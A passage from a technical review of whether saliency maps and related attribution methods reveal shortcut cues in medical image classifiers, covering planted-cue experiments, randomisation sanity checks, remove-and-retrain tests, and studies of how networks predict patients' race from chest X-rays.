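Newer tests have similar results. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports Grad-CAM hit rates on the same benchmark of 0.575 for a convolutional network and 0.381 for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Radiologists had a hit rate of 0.888. In a test on 3D scans in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability*, a blinded radiologist judged that 37 of 150 Grad-CAM maps marked the right slice and that none marked the core of the lesion.

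How well a saliency map matches outlines of disease matters to anyone who wants to use the map to find disease, but it is much less informative about whether the map describes the model. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) included a baseline that used the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, unchanged, for every patient. They treated each pixel's score as a prediction of whether the pixel was inside the outline, and computed the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For pneumothorax, the average outline scored 0.142, and the eight attribution methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224. For pneumonia, it scored 0.465 and beat every method except XRAI, which scores whole regions and reached 0.519. The average outline uses neither the patient's image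 nor the classifier, so a measure on which it does this well cannot be measuring how faithfully a map describes a model.

Saporta and colleagues note that a poor score can come from either a faulty map or a correct map of a model that relies on a shortcut.

A good score is ambiguous too. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes a pneumothorax classifier with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays that showed a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, and 0.770 on X-rays without one. A drain can run through the air pocket that the radiologist outlines, so a map that correctly marked the drain as the shortcut could still score a hit.

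The problem gets worse when the cue is invisible, because the cue may have no boundary. For example, maps of the two versions of the invented pneumonia classifier could match the outline equally well. Race has no region that a radiologist could outline.

Human judgement also has the opposite bias. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that users may reject a map that correctly highlights a shortcut because they expected something else. This is a good reason to prefer tests whose correct answer is known by construction.

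Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether an implausible map is a sign of a wrong prediction. They trained their models on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each map they computed the enrichment, which is the share of attribution inside the chest divided by the chest's share of the image. If the chest fills half the image and receives 80% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.6. This value was typical for the convolutional network, for both correct and false alarms.

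That network's enrichment distinguished correct alarms from false ones with an AUC of 0.48 at the training hospital and 0.62 in Hanoi. The model's own confidence did better at both, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.69. Adding enrichment to a confidence-based detector never raised the AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. At the training hospital, predictions with concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often, so the detector used concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, predictions with concentrated maps were wrong less often.

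Chapagai and colleagues give a mathematical reason not to treat one kind of map as a second opinion. Many convolutional networks average each final feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ cells, multiply the averages by learned weights $w_k$, and add a constant $b$. The raw score is therefore

$$f(x) = b + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} M_{uv}, \qquad M_{uv} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}.$$

The grid $M$ is the class activation map. Grad-CAM computes the same map for such a network, up to scale, before discarding negative values. The cells of $M$ average to the score, apart from the constant, so the map shows how the score divides over the image but contains no separate evidence about whether the score is right.

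### Does the map depend on the model at all?

A weaker test can be run without knowing the correct explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests whether a saliency map changes when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. The weights contain what the network has learned, so a useful map should change. For the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new map. In a deep network, the test randomises the layers cumulatively from the output back to the image, or one layer at a time. A companion test trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it cannot learn the real task, and checks that its map no longer highlights the parts of the image that matter for that task.

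Randomisation tests are useful for studying invisible cues because no human has to recognise anything in the map. Some popular methods did badly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that plain gradient maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomised, and that SmoothGrad maps turned into something like a noisy edge detector. When the method multiplied the gradient by the image, the outline of a bird remained visible throughout, because the bird is in the image whatever the weights are. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also include the image as a factor.

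Arun and colleagues ran the test on chest X-rays. They compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines differences in brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. A method passed if randomisation made its map at least as different from the original as two patients' maps typically are from each other. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. XRAI failed on both, although it had matched the radiologists' outlines best.

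Passing the randomisation check is necessary but not sufficient, and later work found it a weak requirement. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that maps made of random noise easily get high scores, because the noise is different each time it is generated. The paper also argues that the check may give a map a higher score for changing even when the randomisation has barely altered the model's output.

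The result also depends on the images and the procedure. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) placed two objects in the same picture and trained one network to name the first and another to name the second. Both the ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, passed this test, although earlier work had found that methods like guided backpropagation barely respond to a network's later layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that some of the behaviour it measured depends on how the weights are randomised.

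Both of Chapagai and colleagues' networks passed the check with Grad-CAM. The correlation between the original maps and those from a network with a randomised final layer was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer. Although the maps depended heavily on the weights, they rarely matched the radiologists and did not help to detect errors.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Researchers can plant a cue in the training data so that they know what a model relies on. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-rays. They ask whether an explanation could alert her.

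The study used three tasks. The model assigned a child's bone age to one of five stages, from infancy to after puberty, in hand X-rays, graded arthritis from 0 to 4 in knee X-rays, and identified one of ten dog breeds in photographs. For each task, the researchers altered the training images of a single class, such as every hand in the pre-puberty class, by adding a small hospital tag or a pair of vertical stripes, or by blurring only the background. They counted the tag and stripes as visible cues and the blur as a non-visible one.

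Planting a cue does not guarantee that a network will use it, so they measured reliance directly. Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the class that the model predicts for a clean image $x$, and let $x \oplus c$ be the same image with cue $c$ added. If the cue went with class $j$ in training, the spurious score is

$$P\big(\hat{y}(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big).$$

This score is the proportion of images that switch to class $j$ when the cue appears. A model counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. These cut-offs give the study independent proof of what the model does, which audits of real models lack.

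Adebayo and colleagues then compared maps with SSIM in three ways:

- The measure for a known cue compares the spurious model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. High is good.
- The measure for an unknown cue compares the spurious model's map of a clean image with a normal model's map of the same image. High is bad, because the maps give no hint that anything is wrong.
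- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of an image containing the cue. High is bad here too, because the normal model then appears to use a cue that it ignores.

Adebayo and colleagues count an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. These are their averages for the bone-age task.

| Method | Tag, known | Tag, unknown | Tag, false alarm | Blur, known | Blur, unknown | Blur, false alarm |
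| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when the image contained it, but they also tended to mark it when the model did not use it. The normal model's maps of tagged hands had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map for a model that relied on the tag. For dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal models were closer to that ideal (0.76) than those of spurious models (0.71). The sanity checks suggest this may be because some maps follow sharp edges regardless of what the network has learned, and a printed tag consists of sharp edges. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to run an experiment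 such as DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap, but is not enough to show that the model uses the tag.

The attribution maps failed to locate background blur even when the researchers knew where it was. Similarity to the ideal map was at most 0.21 for hands, 0.31 for knees and 0.35 for dogs. Part of this failure may come from the ideal map, which covers the whole background. A network could recognise the blur at the border between the soft background and the sharp hand, and a map that marked only this border would be correct but score poorly. The size of the failure is also uncertain, because an appendix table that appears to report the same comparison under another name gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for blurred hands.

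### Was the unknown cue really undetectable?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps cannot conclusively reveal a cue the user does not already suspect. For guided backpropagation on the tag, this follows directly from the results, because its maps of clean hands hardly changed when the model had learned the shortcut (similarity 0.75). But the other three methods' maps of clean hands did change, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale.

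The engineer in the example could not have noticed the difference, however, because she has only one model. She would need a normal model for the same task, and if she had one that she knew to be normal, she could deploy it. Even then the difference would be hard to interpret, because none of the measures compares two normal models with each other. Networks can produce different maps just because they had different random starts. When Arun and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same pneumothorax data, the SmoothGrad maps of the two copies had an SSIM of only 0.18. The task and images were different, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but this result makes it plausible that much of the change in the hand maps had nothing to do with the tag.

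The researchers then examined the question with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a random half about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influence rankings, or only the model's predictions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept for which the user supplies example images. Influence ranking lists the training images that most affected a prediction. The median ratings were as follows.

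| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are ineffective when users don't know the cue. The SmoothGrad results are a little more encouraging. Without any warning, people who saw the maps gave the normal model a 4 and the spurious one a 3, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The maps seem to have caused some unease, but a 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital would probably not withdraw a model because its reviewers felt neutral about it. The participants were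 also not radiologists, and medians on a five-point scale hide a lot of variation, so the study provides little evidence about how well a trained reader might do with an X-ray.

### A classifier that reads the maps

In one reply to this study, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) accepted that people had failed, but suspected that the maps contained the evidence and people could not see it. They replaced the human user with a second neural network, here called the detector, which receives a map and predicts whether the model being explained relies on a planted cue.

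For each cue, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, each from a different random start. They trained the detector on maps from 70 models of each type and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each type, made with images left out of training. The score is the detector's accuracy, so 0.5 is chance. Using many models matters because a detector trained on a single pair could learn accidental differences between those two networks.

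The theory behind the score comes from information theory. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of maps from models that use the cue and $P_0$ the distribution from models that do not. With equal numbers of both, the lowest average loss that any detector can reach, in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_0, P_1),$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical, in which case the detector is left with the full 1 bit of uncertainty of a coin flip. It is 1 if they never overlap, and then a perfect detector exists. Real detectors were not good enough for their loss to estimate this quantity reliably, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

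The planted shortcut was a square in a corner, a vertical stripe, or faint random noise on every pixel. The images came from two collections of simple shapes, the flat dSprites and the rendered 3dshapes. The detector's accuracy was measured with integrated gradients as the attribution method.

| Planted cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without the cue | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes without the cue |
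| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The columns for other classes cover images that neither showed the cue nor belonged to the class associated with it. A person would find nothing suspicious in these images' maps, but the detector still did better than chance on dSprites and was almost always right on 3dshapes. It also worked when the cue was noise covering the whole image, though on dSprites it did less well with the noise than with the square and stripe.

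Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with using SSIM to judge attribution methods. They invented an ideal method, which marks exactly what a model uses, and a useless one, which returns noise. The known-cue measure gave the ideal method 1.000 and the useless one 0.965, while Cardozo's score gave them 0.82 and 0.51. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had estimated that two random images have an SSIM near zero, so SSIM evidently depends on how the software prepares the maps. Their verbal scale from weak to high similarity may not mean much outside their setup.

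The detector may succeed for a less interesting reason, though. Training on noisy or striped images could leave a general trace in a network, such as smoother gradients everywhere, and the detector might recognise that trace without any information about the cue. That would explain why it works on unrelated images. It would also mean that correctly detecting a model's reliance on a cue would not identify the cue.

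Each detector learned from 140 models whose makers knew which of them had the cue, so the cue was unknown only in a limited sense. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on race has no such collection. She could perhaps build one without identifying the cue, by resampling the training data so that race predicts the diagnosis for half of the models and not for the rest. We don't know whether a detector trained this way would work on a hospital's own model, and results on simple shapes are weak evidence about X-rays.

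### Planted cues in newer medical studies

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2025) added three artificial cues to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions: noise over the whole image (meant to imitate the effects of scanners and imaging protocols), a small square in a fixed place, and a square in a random place. The cues were correlated with the diagnosis in the training images but balanced across classes in the test images, so a model that relied on them would lose accuracy. The purpose was to test a way of training models that avoid the shortcut, not to test whether an attribution map would reveal it.

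The same kind of experiment suggests which layer to compute a map from. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* reports that noise spread over an image emerges as a shortcut in a network's earlier layers, and squares in the later ones. If a natural invisible cue behaves like the noise, a Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer may not reveal it well. However, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* notes that standard CAM methods tend to give noisy maps at shallower layers.

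Better methods can score very well when the correct explanation is a set of pixels. On a synthetic dataset, *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) measured an overlap with the true regions of 30.7% for Grad-CAM and 91.4% for its own method, which generates an altered image and takes the difference from the original. The researchers chose both the test and the competing methods, and the result covers only cues that occupy a region of the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that most analyses of attribution maps assume a human can see the cue.

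### From planted cues to natural ones

Software adds a planted cue to an image and leaves everything else alone, so the researcher can compare the image with and without the cue to compute a spurious score. This may not be possible with a natural cue. If race is associated with slight differences in bone density, soft tissue and exposure all at once, there is no clean version of the same X-ray to compare. The researcher also knows what was planted, even when it is blur or noise, because somebody had to name the cue and write code to add it.

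A natural cue can be simple. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that datasets for recognising AI-generated pictures commonly store real photographs as JPEG files and generated ones as PNG files. A detector can learn the compression traces, which nobody planted and few people would see, and the paper calls the resulting attribution map "a faithful map of the wrong cause". Converting all the images to one format tests whether the file format is the cue, but someone has to think of the format first, and nobody would get that idea from the map.

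Failure on these tests is therefore more informative than success. If a method cannot mark a strong blur in a known place, there is little reason to trust it with a weaker cue in an unknown place, but a method that marks a hospital tag may still fail on tissue texture. Even failure is not conclusive, because a natural cue could be more concentrated than a blurred background. The hand X-rays in which a network recognised sex may be an example, if the network used the joints that its maps marked.

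Planted cues are also unusually strong. A spurious score above 0.85 means that the cue overrides almost everything else in the image, but reliance on a naturally occurring cue can be much weaker and still do harm. The version of the invented pneumonia classifier that uses contrast raises an alarm at clinic A when the whitening $h_1$ exceeds 0.69, and at clinic B, where images have less contrast, only when $h_1$ exceeds 1.19. If a third of the patients who trigger an alarm at clinic A have values between these two numbers, lowering the contrast of their X-rays would cancel their alarms, so the spurious score is 0.33. This model is neither spurious nor normal by Adebayo and colleagues' cut-offs, and their results do not cover it. Yet it would miss one in three of the patients it flags at clinic A if clinic B's machine took their X-rays.

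## Removing parts of the image to find where race information lies

When the cue is unknown, researchers can remove part of the image and test whether a network can still predict race from the rest. Gichoya and colleagues did this to chest X-rays in more than ten ways. They also checked whether recorded patient characteristics, such as body-mass index, could explain the predictions. The removal experiments used MIMIC-CXR, and one also used CheXpert. Both are public collections of chest X-rays.

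### Accuracy on intact images

The study used nine datasets and ordinary convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Outside chest X-rays, the datasets had too few Asian patients, so the networks distinguished only Black from White patients.

| Images | Training data | Patients | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC-CXR | 53,073 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
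| Chest X-ray | CheXpert | 65,400 | 0.98 | 0.92–0.97 |
| Chest X-ray | Emory | 90,518 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Chest CT, whole scan | National Lung Screening Trial | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87, 0.90 |
| Mammogram | Emory | 27,160 | 0.81 | not tested |
| Neck X-ray | Emory | 997 | 0.91 | not tested |
| Hand X-ray | Digital Hand Atlas | 691 | 0.87 | not tested |

These numbers are only approximate, despite being given to two decimal places. The article gives 0.87 for hand X-rays in one table and 0.91 in another. For mammograms, the preprint by Banerjee and colleagues gives 0.91 in one table and 0.84 in another, and the published figure is 0.81. The removal experiments build on the chest X-ray results, which vary less.

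In an earlier study, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) got a much weaker result for race. They studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital. Their networks recognised sex with an AUC of 0.96, and age and body-mass index with AUCs of at least 0.90. Their AUC for race was only 0.66 (interval 0.54 to 0.79), as reported by Gichoya and colleagues.

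Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training procedure may explain the conflict. By their account, Jabbour and colleagues first trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and then adjusted only the final layers on data from their own patients, so a mismatch between the datasets' labels could have hurt performance. Gichoya and colleagues could not test this because they had no access to the respiratory-failure dataset.

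The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If Jabbour and colleagues used the same procedure for every attribute, it did little to reduce accuracy for sex, age or body-mass index. A network can also predict race when only its final layer is trained, since Banerjee and colleagues' probe was trained this way and reached 0.86 for Black patients. But that probe was trained on tens of thousands of patients, so the small sample may be part of the explanation. Severe lung disease might also obscure whatever reveals race. Running one procedure on both sets of images would help settle this.

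### Removing information before or after training

Masking part of the image at test time shows whether an existing classifier relies on that part, while retraining on masked images shows whether the rest of the image contains race information. Suppose every X-ray contains two perfect copies of a race cue, one in each half, and a trained classifier uses only the left copy. Hiding the left half of the test images lowers its AUC to 0.5. A new network trained and tested with the left half hidden reaches an AUC of 1.0, because it learns the right copy.

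Masking at test time is seriously flawed because the classifier receives images unlike any in its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each test photograph with an average value reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, close to guessing among 1,000 categories. But new networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the original network failed mainly because the damaged photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

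Hooker and colleagues built on this result with remove-and-retrain, a test of attribution methods. The researcher ranks the pixels of every image by attribution score and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% in both the training and the test images. She then trains five networks from scratch at each level. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall faster than when she replaces random pixels. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better. One averages the squared gradients, and the other takes the variance of the gradients.

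Retraining also avoids a problem with suppressors, the uninformative features that a model uses to cancel noise. Hooker and colleagues made an artificial dataset with 16 features that shared a disturbance, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The original model's accuracy fell quickly because it had been using those features to cancel the disturbance. Retrained models lost no accuracy until they began to lose informative features.

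Remove-and-retrain, however, tests a retrained network rather than the one under investigation. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that it measures which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not to any specific prediction. The test may also favor smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on small photographs and found that smoothing one method's maps made their results as good as the best.

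A high AUC after retraining proves that the remaining image contains information about race. A low AUC is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a different network, or the same one trained on more data, might still predict race from what remains.

### Every removal and its result

The results below come from the published article and the supplement to the preprint. Ranges show how results varied across racial groups or filter settings. The network used for most of these tests had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94 on intact images. The network used for the shrunken images had an AUC of 0.97 at 320 by 320 pixels.

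| Change to the X-ray | New network trained? | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shrink to 160 × 160 pixels | Yes | 0.95–0.96 |
| Shrink to 32 × 32 pixels | Yes | 0.78–0.79 |
| Shrink to 4 × 4 pixels | Yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| Keep one band of frequencies | Yes | 0.75–0.91 (White patients) |
| Remove one band of frequencies | Yes | 0.82–0.91 (White patients) |
| Clip the brightest pixels | Yes | 0.96 (Black patients) |
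| Remove one of nine patches | Yes | 0.90–0.91 (White patients) |
| Keep only one of nine patches | Yes | 0.60–0.88 (White patients) |
| Add noise | No | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blur | No | 0.64–0.72 |
| Hide the lungs | No | 0.85–0.87 |
| Hide everything except the lungs | No | 0.68–0.74 |
| Hide the area marked by Grad-CAM | No | at least 0.67 |

### What new networks learned from damaged X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues filtered each X-ray using its Fourier transform, which can be drawn as a plane with the coarsest waves at the centre and the finest at the edge. A low-pass filter deletes everything outside a central circle, which blurs the image, while a high-pass filter deletes everything inside the circle, which leaves only fine detail. The researchers then turned the filtered transforms back into images and trained new networks on them.

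With the low-pass filter, performance held up until the circle had shrunk to a diameter of about 10, at which point the images were badly degraded. With the high-pass filter, performance stayed high even after the filter removed everything within a diameter of 100, which left images that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. Networks can therefore learn to predict race from either coarse structure or fine detail alone, but these results don't show which one a network uses when it has both.

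A network trained only on the frequencies between diameters 50 and 75 had an AUC of 0.87 for White patients, so that band contains a lot of information about race. A network trained on everything except that band had an AUC of 0.91, so the band was not necessary for predicting race.

A 4 by 4 pixel X-ray has only 16 brightness values, too few to show a rib or blood vessel. They roughly record how bright the shoulders, lungs and upper abdomen are relative to each other. Even this crude pattern is associated with race, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.66, though that is far below the original performance. Body shape, posture and exposure could all affect the pattern. By contrast, the average brightness of different tissues predicted race no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50.

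Earlier studies had found higher average bone density in Black patients, which made it a plausible source of race information. Gichoya and colleagues capped all bright pixels at 60% intensity, which flattens the differences within dense bone, and trained new networks on the result. The AUC for Black patients was 0.960 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert, so the networks could predict race without differences among the brightest pixels. The skeleton could still be a source, because capping the brightness leaves the outlines of the bones in place. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check how much bone information remained.

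For the patch experiments, they divided each X-ray into a grid of three by three. Some networks trained on images with one patch set to zero, and others on a single patch enlarged to full size. Removing a patch made almost no difference, whichever one it was. These were the results for single patches, again for White patients against everyone else:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
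| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Gichoya and colleagues write that, in most cases, one ninth of the image was enough for almost the same performance as the whole image. The preprint's numbers support this for patches in the top row, but networks given a patch from the middle row scored about 0.1 below the 0.91 that networks reached with eight patches, and those given one from the bottom row scored lower still. Technicians often put markers in the top corners. However, the top centre patch did slightly better than either top corner, and removing any one corner had almost no effect, so a marker in one corner cannot be the whole explanation.

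### What an existing classifier needed

The noise and blur tests changed only the test images, and the classifier did much worse on them. But new networks trained on images of only 40 by 40 pixels still reached 0.81 to 0.84, even though shrinking removes fine detail much as blurring does, so the drop alone doesn't show that race information is fragile. We don't know the strength of the blur, so we can compare these results only loosely, but we would expect such a gap from Hooker and colleagues' experiment. The exact size of the drop is also uncertain. A table in the preprint's supplement gives 0.64 to 0.72 for noise and 0.59 to 0.64 for blur, but the published article gives 0.64 to 0.72 for blur.

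For the lung test, a segmentation program separated the lungs from the rest of the image in about 2,700 X-rays. The classifier did better on images with the lungs removed than on images of the lungs alone, and Gichoya and colleagues conclude that it probably combined information from the lungs and the rest of the image. The test can't establish how much comes from each. Isolated lungs look less like a normal X-ray than an image with the lungs hidden does, so unfamiliarity could explain some of the difference. Both versions also preserve the outline of the lungs, so if the classifier relied on lung shape, neither version would remove that cue.

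The test most relevant to attribution used Grad-CAM maps of the race classifier. The researchers covered the smallest rectangle containing every pixel above a threshold on the map, then ran the same classifier again. The published article reports that the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The preprint's text puts it above 0.86, but the table in its supplement lists 0.88 for Asian patients and 0.79 for Black and White patients.

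By any of these figures, the classifier could still recognise race better than chance from the area outside the rectangle. Covering a random rectangle of the same size might have caused the same drop, and neither the article nor the preprint describes such a control, so the drop does not show that the maps were right. DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap was more convincing partly because they compared it with 1,000 random patches.

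A remove-and-retrain version would cover the rectangles in the training images too, and compare the result with that of covering random rectangles. However, each rectangle's position depends on the original classifier's response to the image, so a new network might learn to predict race from that position.

### The same information in many places

Removing one part of the image at a time works badly when other parts contain the same information. Hooker and colleagues warn that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is removed. Attribution scores have the same problem, as in the earlier example where nine patches all carry the cue. It is then more informative to keep only one part than to remove only one.

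A rough calculation from the patch results suggests how much the patches overlap. Assume that a network's scores for two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If several sources of information are independent within each group, the best combination of them has

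$$d^2 = d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_k^2.$$

Putting the nine single-patch AUCs into these formulas gives a $d$ of 3.8 and a combined AUC of about 0.997. On intact images, the same type of network reached an AUC of 0.94, which corresponds to a $d$ of 2.2, and the best network for this dataset reached 0.98, a $d$ of 2.9. The patches therefore seem to contain much of the same information. This is only a rough estimate of the overlap, because the calculation assumes bell curves and enlarging a patch may have let networks use finer detail than they could in a whole X-ray.

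This pattern could result from one property that affects the whole X-ray, such as exposure or the texture of soft tissue, or from different cues in different places that tend to occur in the same patients.

Gichoya and colleagues infer that selectively removing race information from medical images may be impossible, and recommend checking models for racial bias and designing them to equalise outcomes. *Drop the shortcuts*, a later study of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, reports that altering the training images (image augmentation) decreases AI detection of race. Both findings may hold, because a network can learn to encode less information about race even if the X-ray contains as much as before.

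### Checks on patient characteristics

Racial groups differ on average in health and body build, and an X-ray might show some of these differences. Gichoya and colleagues trained simple models to predict race from hospital records alone.

| Recorded information | Dataset | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body-mass index | CheXpert | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Emory mammograms | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 |
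| 14 disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | 0.54–0.61 |
| 14 disease labels | CheXpert | 0.52–0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | Emory chest X-rays | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these performed nearly as well as the networks that used images. The researchers also tested the image networks within groups of similar patients. AUCs were between 0.92 and 0.99 within groups of similar body-mass index, and between 0.91 and 0.95 among X-rays labelled "no finding". Results were similar for men and women, and did not differ appreciably between age groups. Race should have been easier to recognise in older patients if the networks had been detecting the accumulated effects of discrimination and stress on health.

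The checks cover only what the records contain. Body-mass index summarizes a person's build in one number based on height and weight, while a chest X-ray shows the width of the shoulders, the shape of the ribcage and the thickness of the soft tissue. A disease label may record that the heart is enlarged but not by how much. The low AUCs show that the recorded variables cannot explain the networks' performance, but the image may contain much more detailed information about the same characteristics.

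The article's summary table lists an unusually low AUC of 0.75 for Black patients after training on a version of MIMIC-CXR with equal disease distribution. The table refers to the appendix for this run, but the text does not discuss it and the preprint does not include it. The low AUC could mean that the network normally gets much of its information about race from differences in disease. But balancing the diseases may also have required discarding most of the training images, and a network trained on fewer images would do worse anyway.

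The "no finding" result counts against the first explanation. All of those patients had the same label, so differences in labelled disease could not reveal their race, yet the AUC for Black patients was 0.949. Undiagnosed or mild disease could still differ between groups. Training another network on an equally small set of unbalanced images would show how much of the drop comes from the sample size. Without that comparison, 0.75 is weak evidence that disease matters, though enough to keep the question open.

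### Whether the networks use a proxy

In their discussion, Gichoya and colleagues conclude that they could not isolate any region, frequency range or common patient characteristic responsible for the predictions, and their experiments support this. The abstract makes the stronger claim that race detection is "not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". The preprint's abstract had ruled out only "trivial proxies", which is easier to defend.

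The broader claim cannot be literally true. Race here is a social category, so a network that predicts it from an X-ray must use some associated physical property as a proxy. The experiments show that no single proxy on the researchers' list is enough to explain the predictions.

A combination could be. Gichoya and colleagues accept that an aggregation of the features they tested, along with others, might be partly responsible. The same formulas show how many weak cues this would take. A cue with an AUC of 0.60 has $d/\sqrt{2} = 0.253$, and an AUC of 0.98 requires 2.054, so the number of independent cues is

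$$k = \left(\frac{2.054}{0.253}\right)^2 \approx 66.$$

If each cue had an AUC of 0.70, 16 cues would be enough. Real cues would overlap, so more would be needed, but an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 values that could contain them. Each cue would fail the study's checks if tested on its own, and removing it would barely change the result.

The study also could not fully rule out differences in hospital procedure as the explanation. The networks could still predict race at other hospitals, and when researchers trained them on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location. Their performance fell but stayed above chance on CheXphoto, a dataset of digitised copies of CheXpert X-rays. These results make it unlikely that the networks merely recognised which hospital or machine an image came from. But a single machine can produce images with different exposure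 or framing for different patients, and these differences could recur wherever technicians follow similar habits. Later researchers therefore tested acquisition settings directly.

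## Image acquisition and patient traits as possible sources of the signal

An alternative to removing parts of the image is to test whether a candidate cause, such as the patient's age or the X-ray tube voltage, accounts for the race prediction. The usual candidates are confounders, meaning variables associated with both the patient's race and the appearance of the image.

An accurate prediction need not reflect any biological link. Hill and colleagues trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American arthritis study, to predict whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health, the hospital system behind the study, reports "surprising levels of accuracy". *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an essay on the language people use about AI, calls the accuracy moderate and the accompanying saliency maps spurious. Avoiding beans would not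 be expected to change the knee, but diet may vary with sex, body weight or the clinic that took the X-ray, and any of these could affect the image. Someone who saw only the accuracy and the maps might wrongly conclude that eating beans affects the joint.

Race models for chest X-rays are much more accurate than that, so a single loose association is unlikely to explain them.

### What a test of a candidate can show

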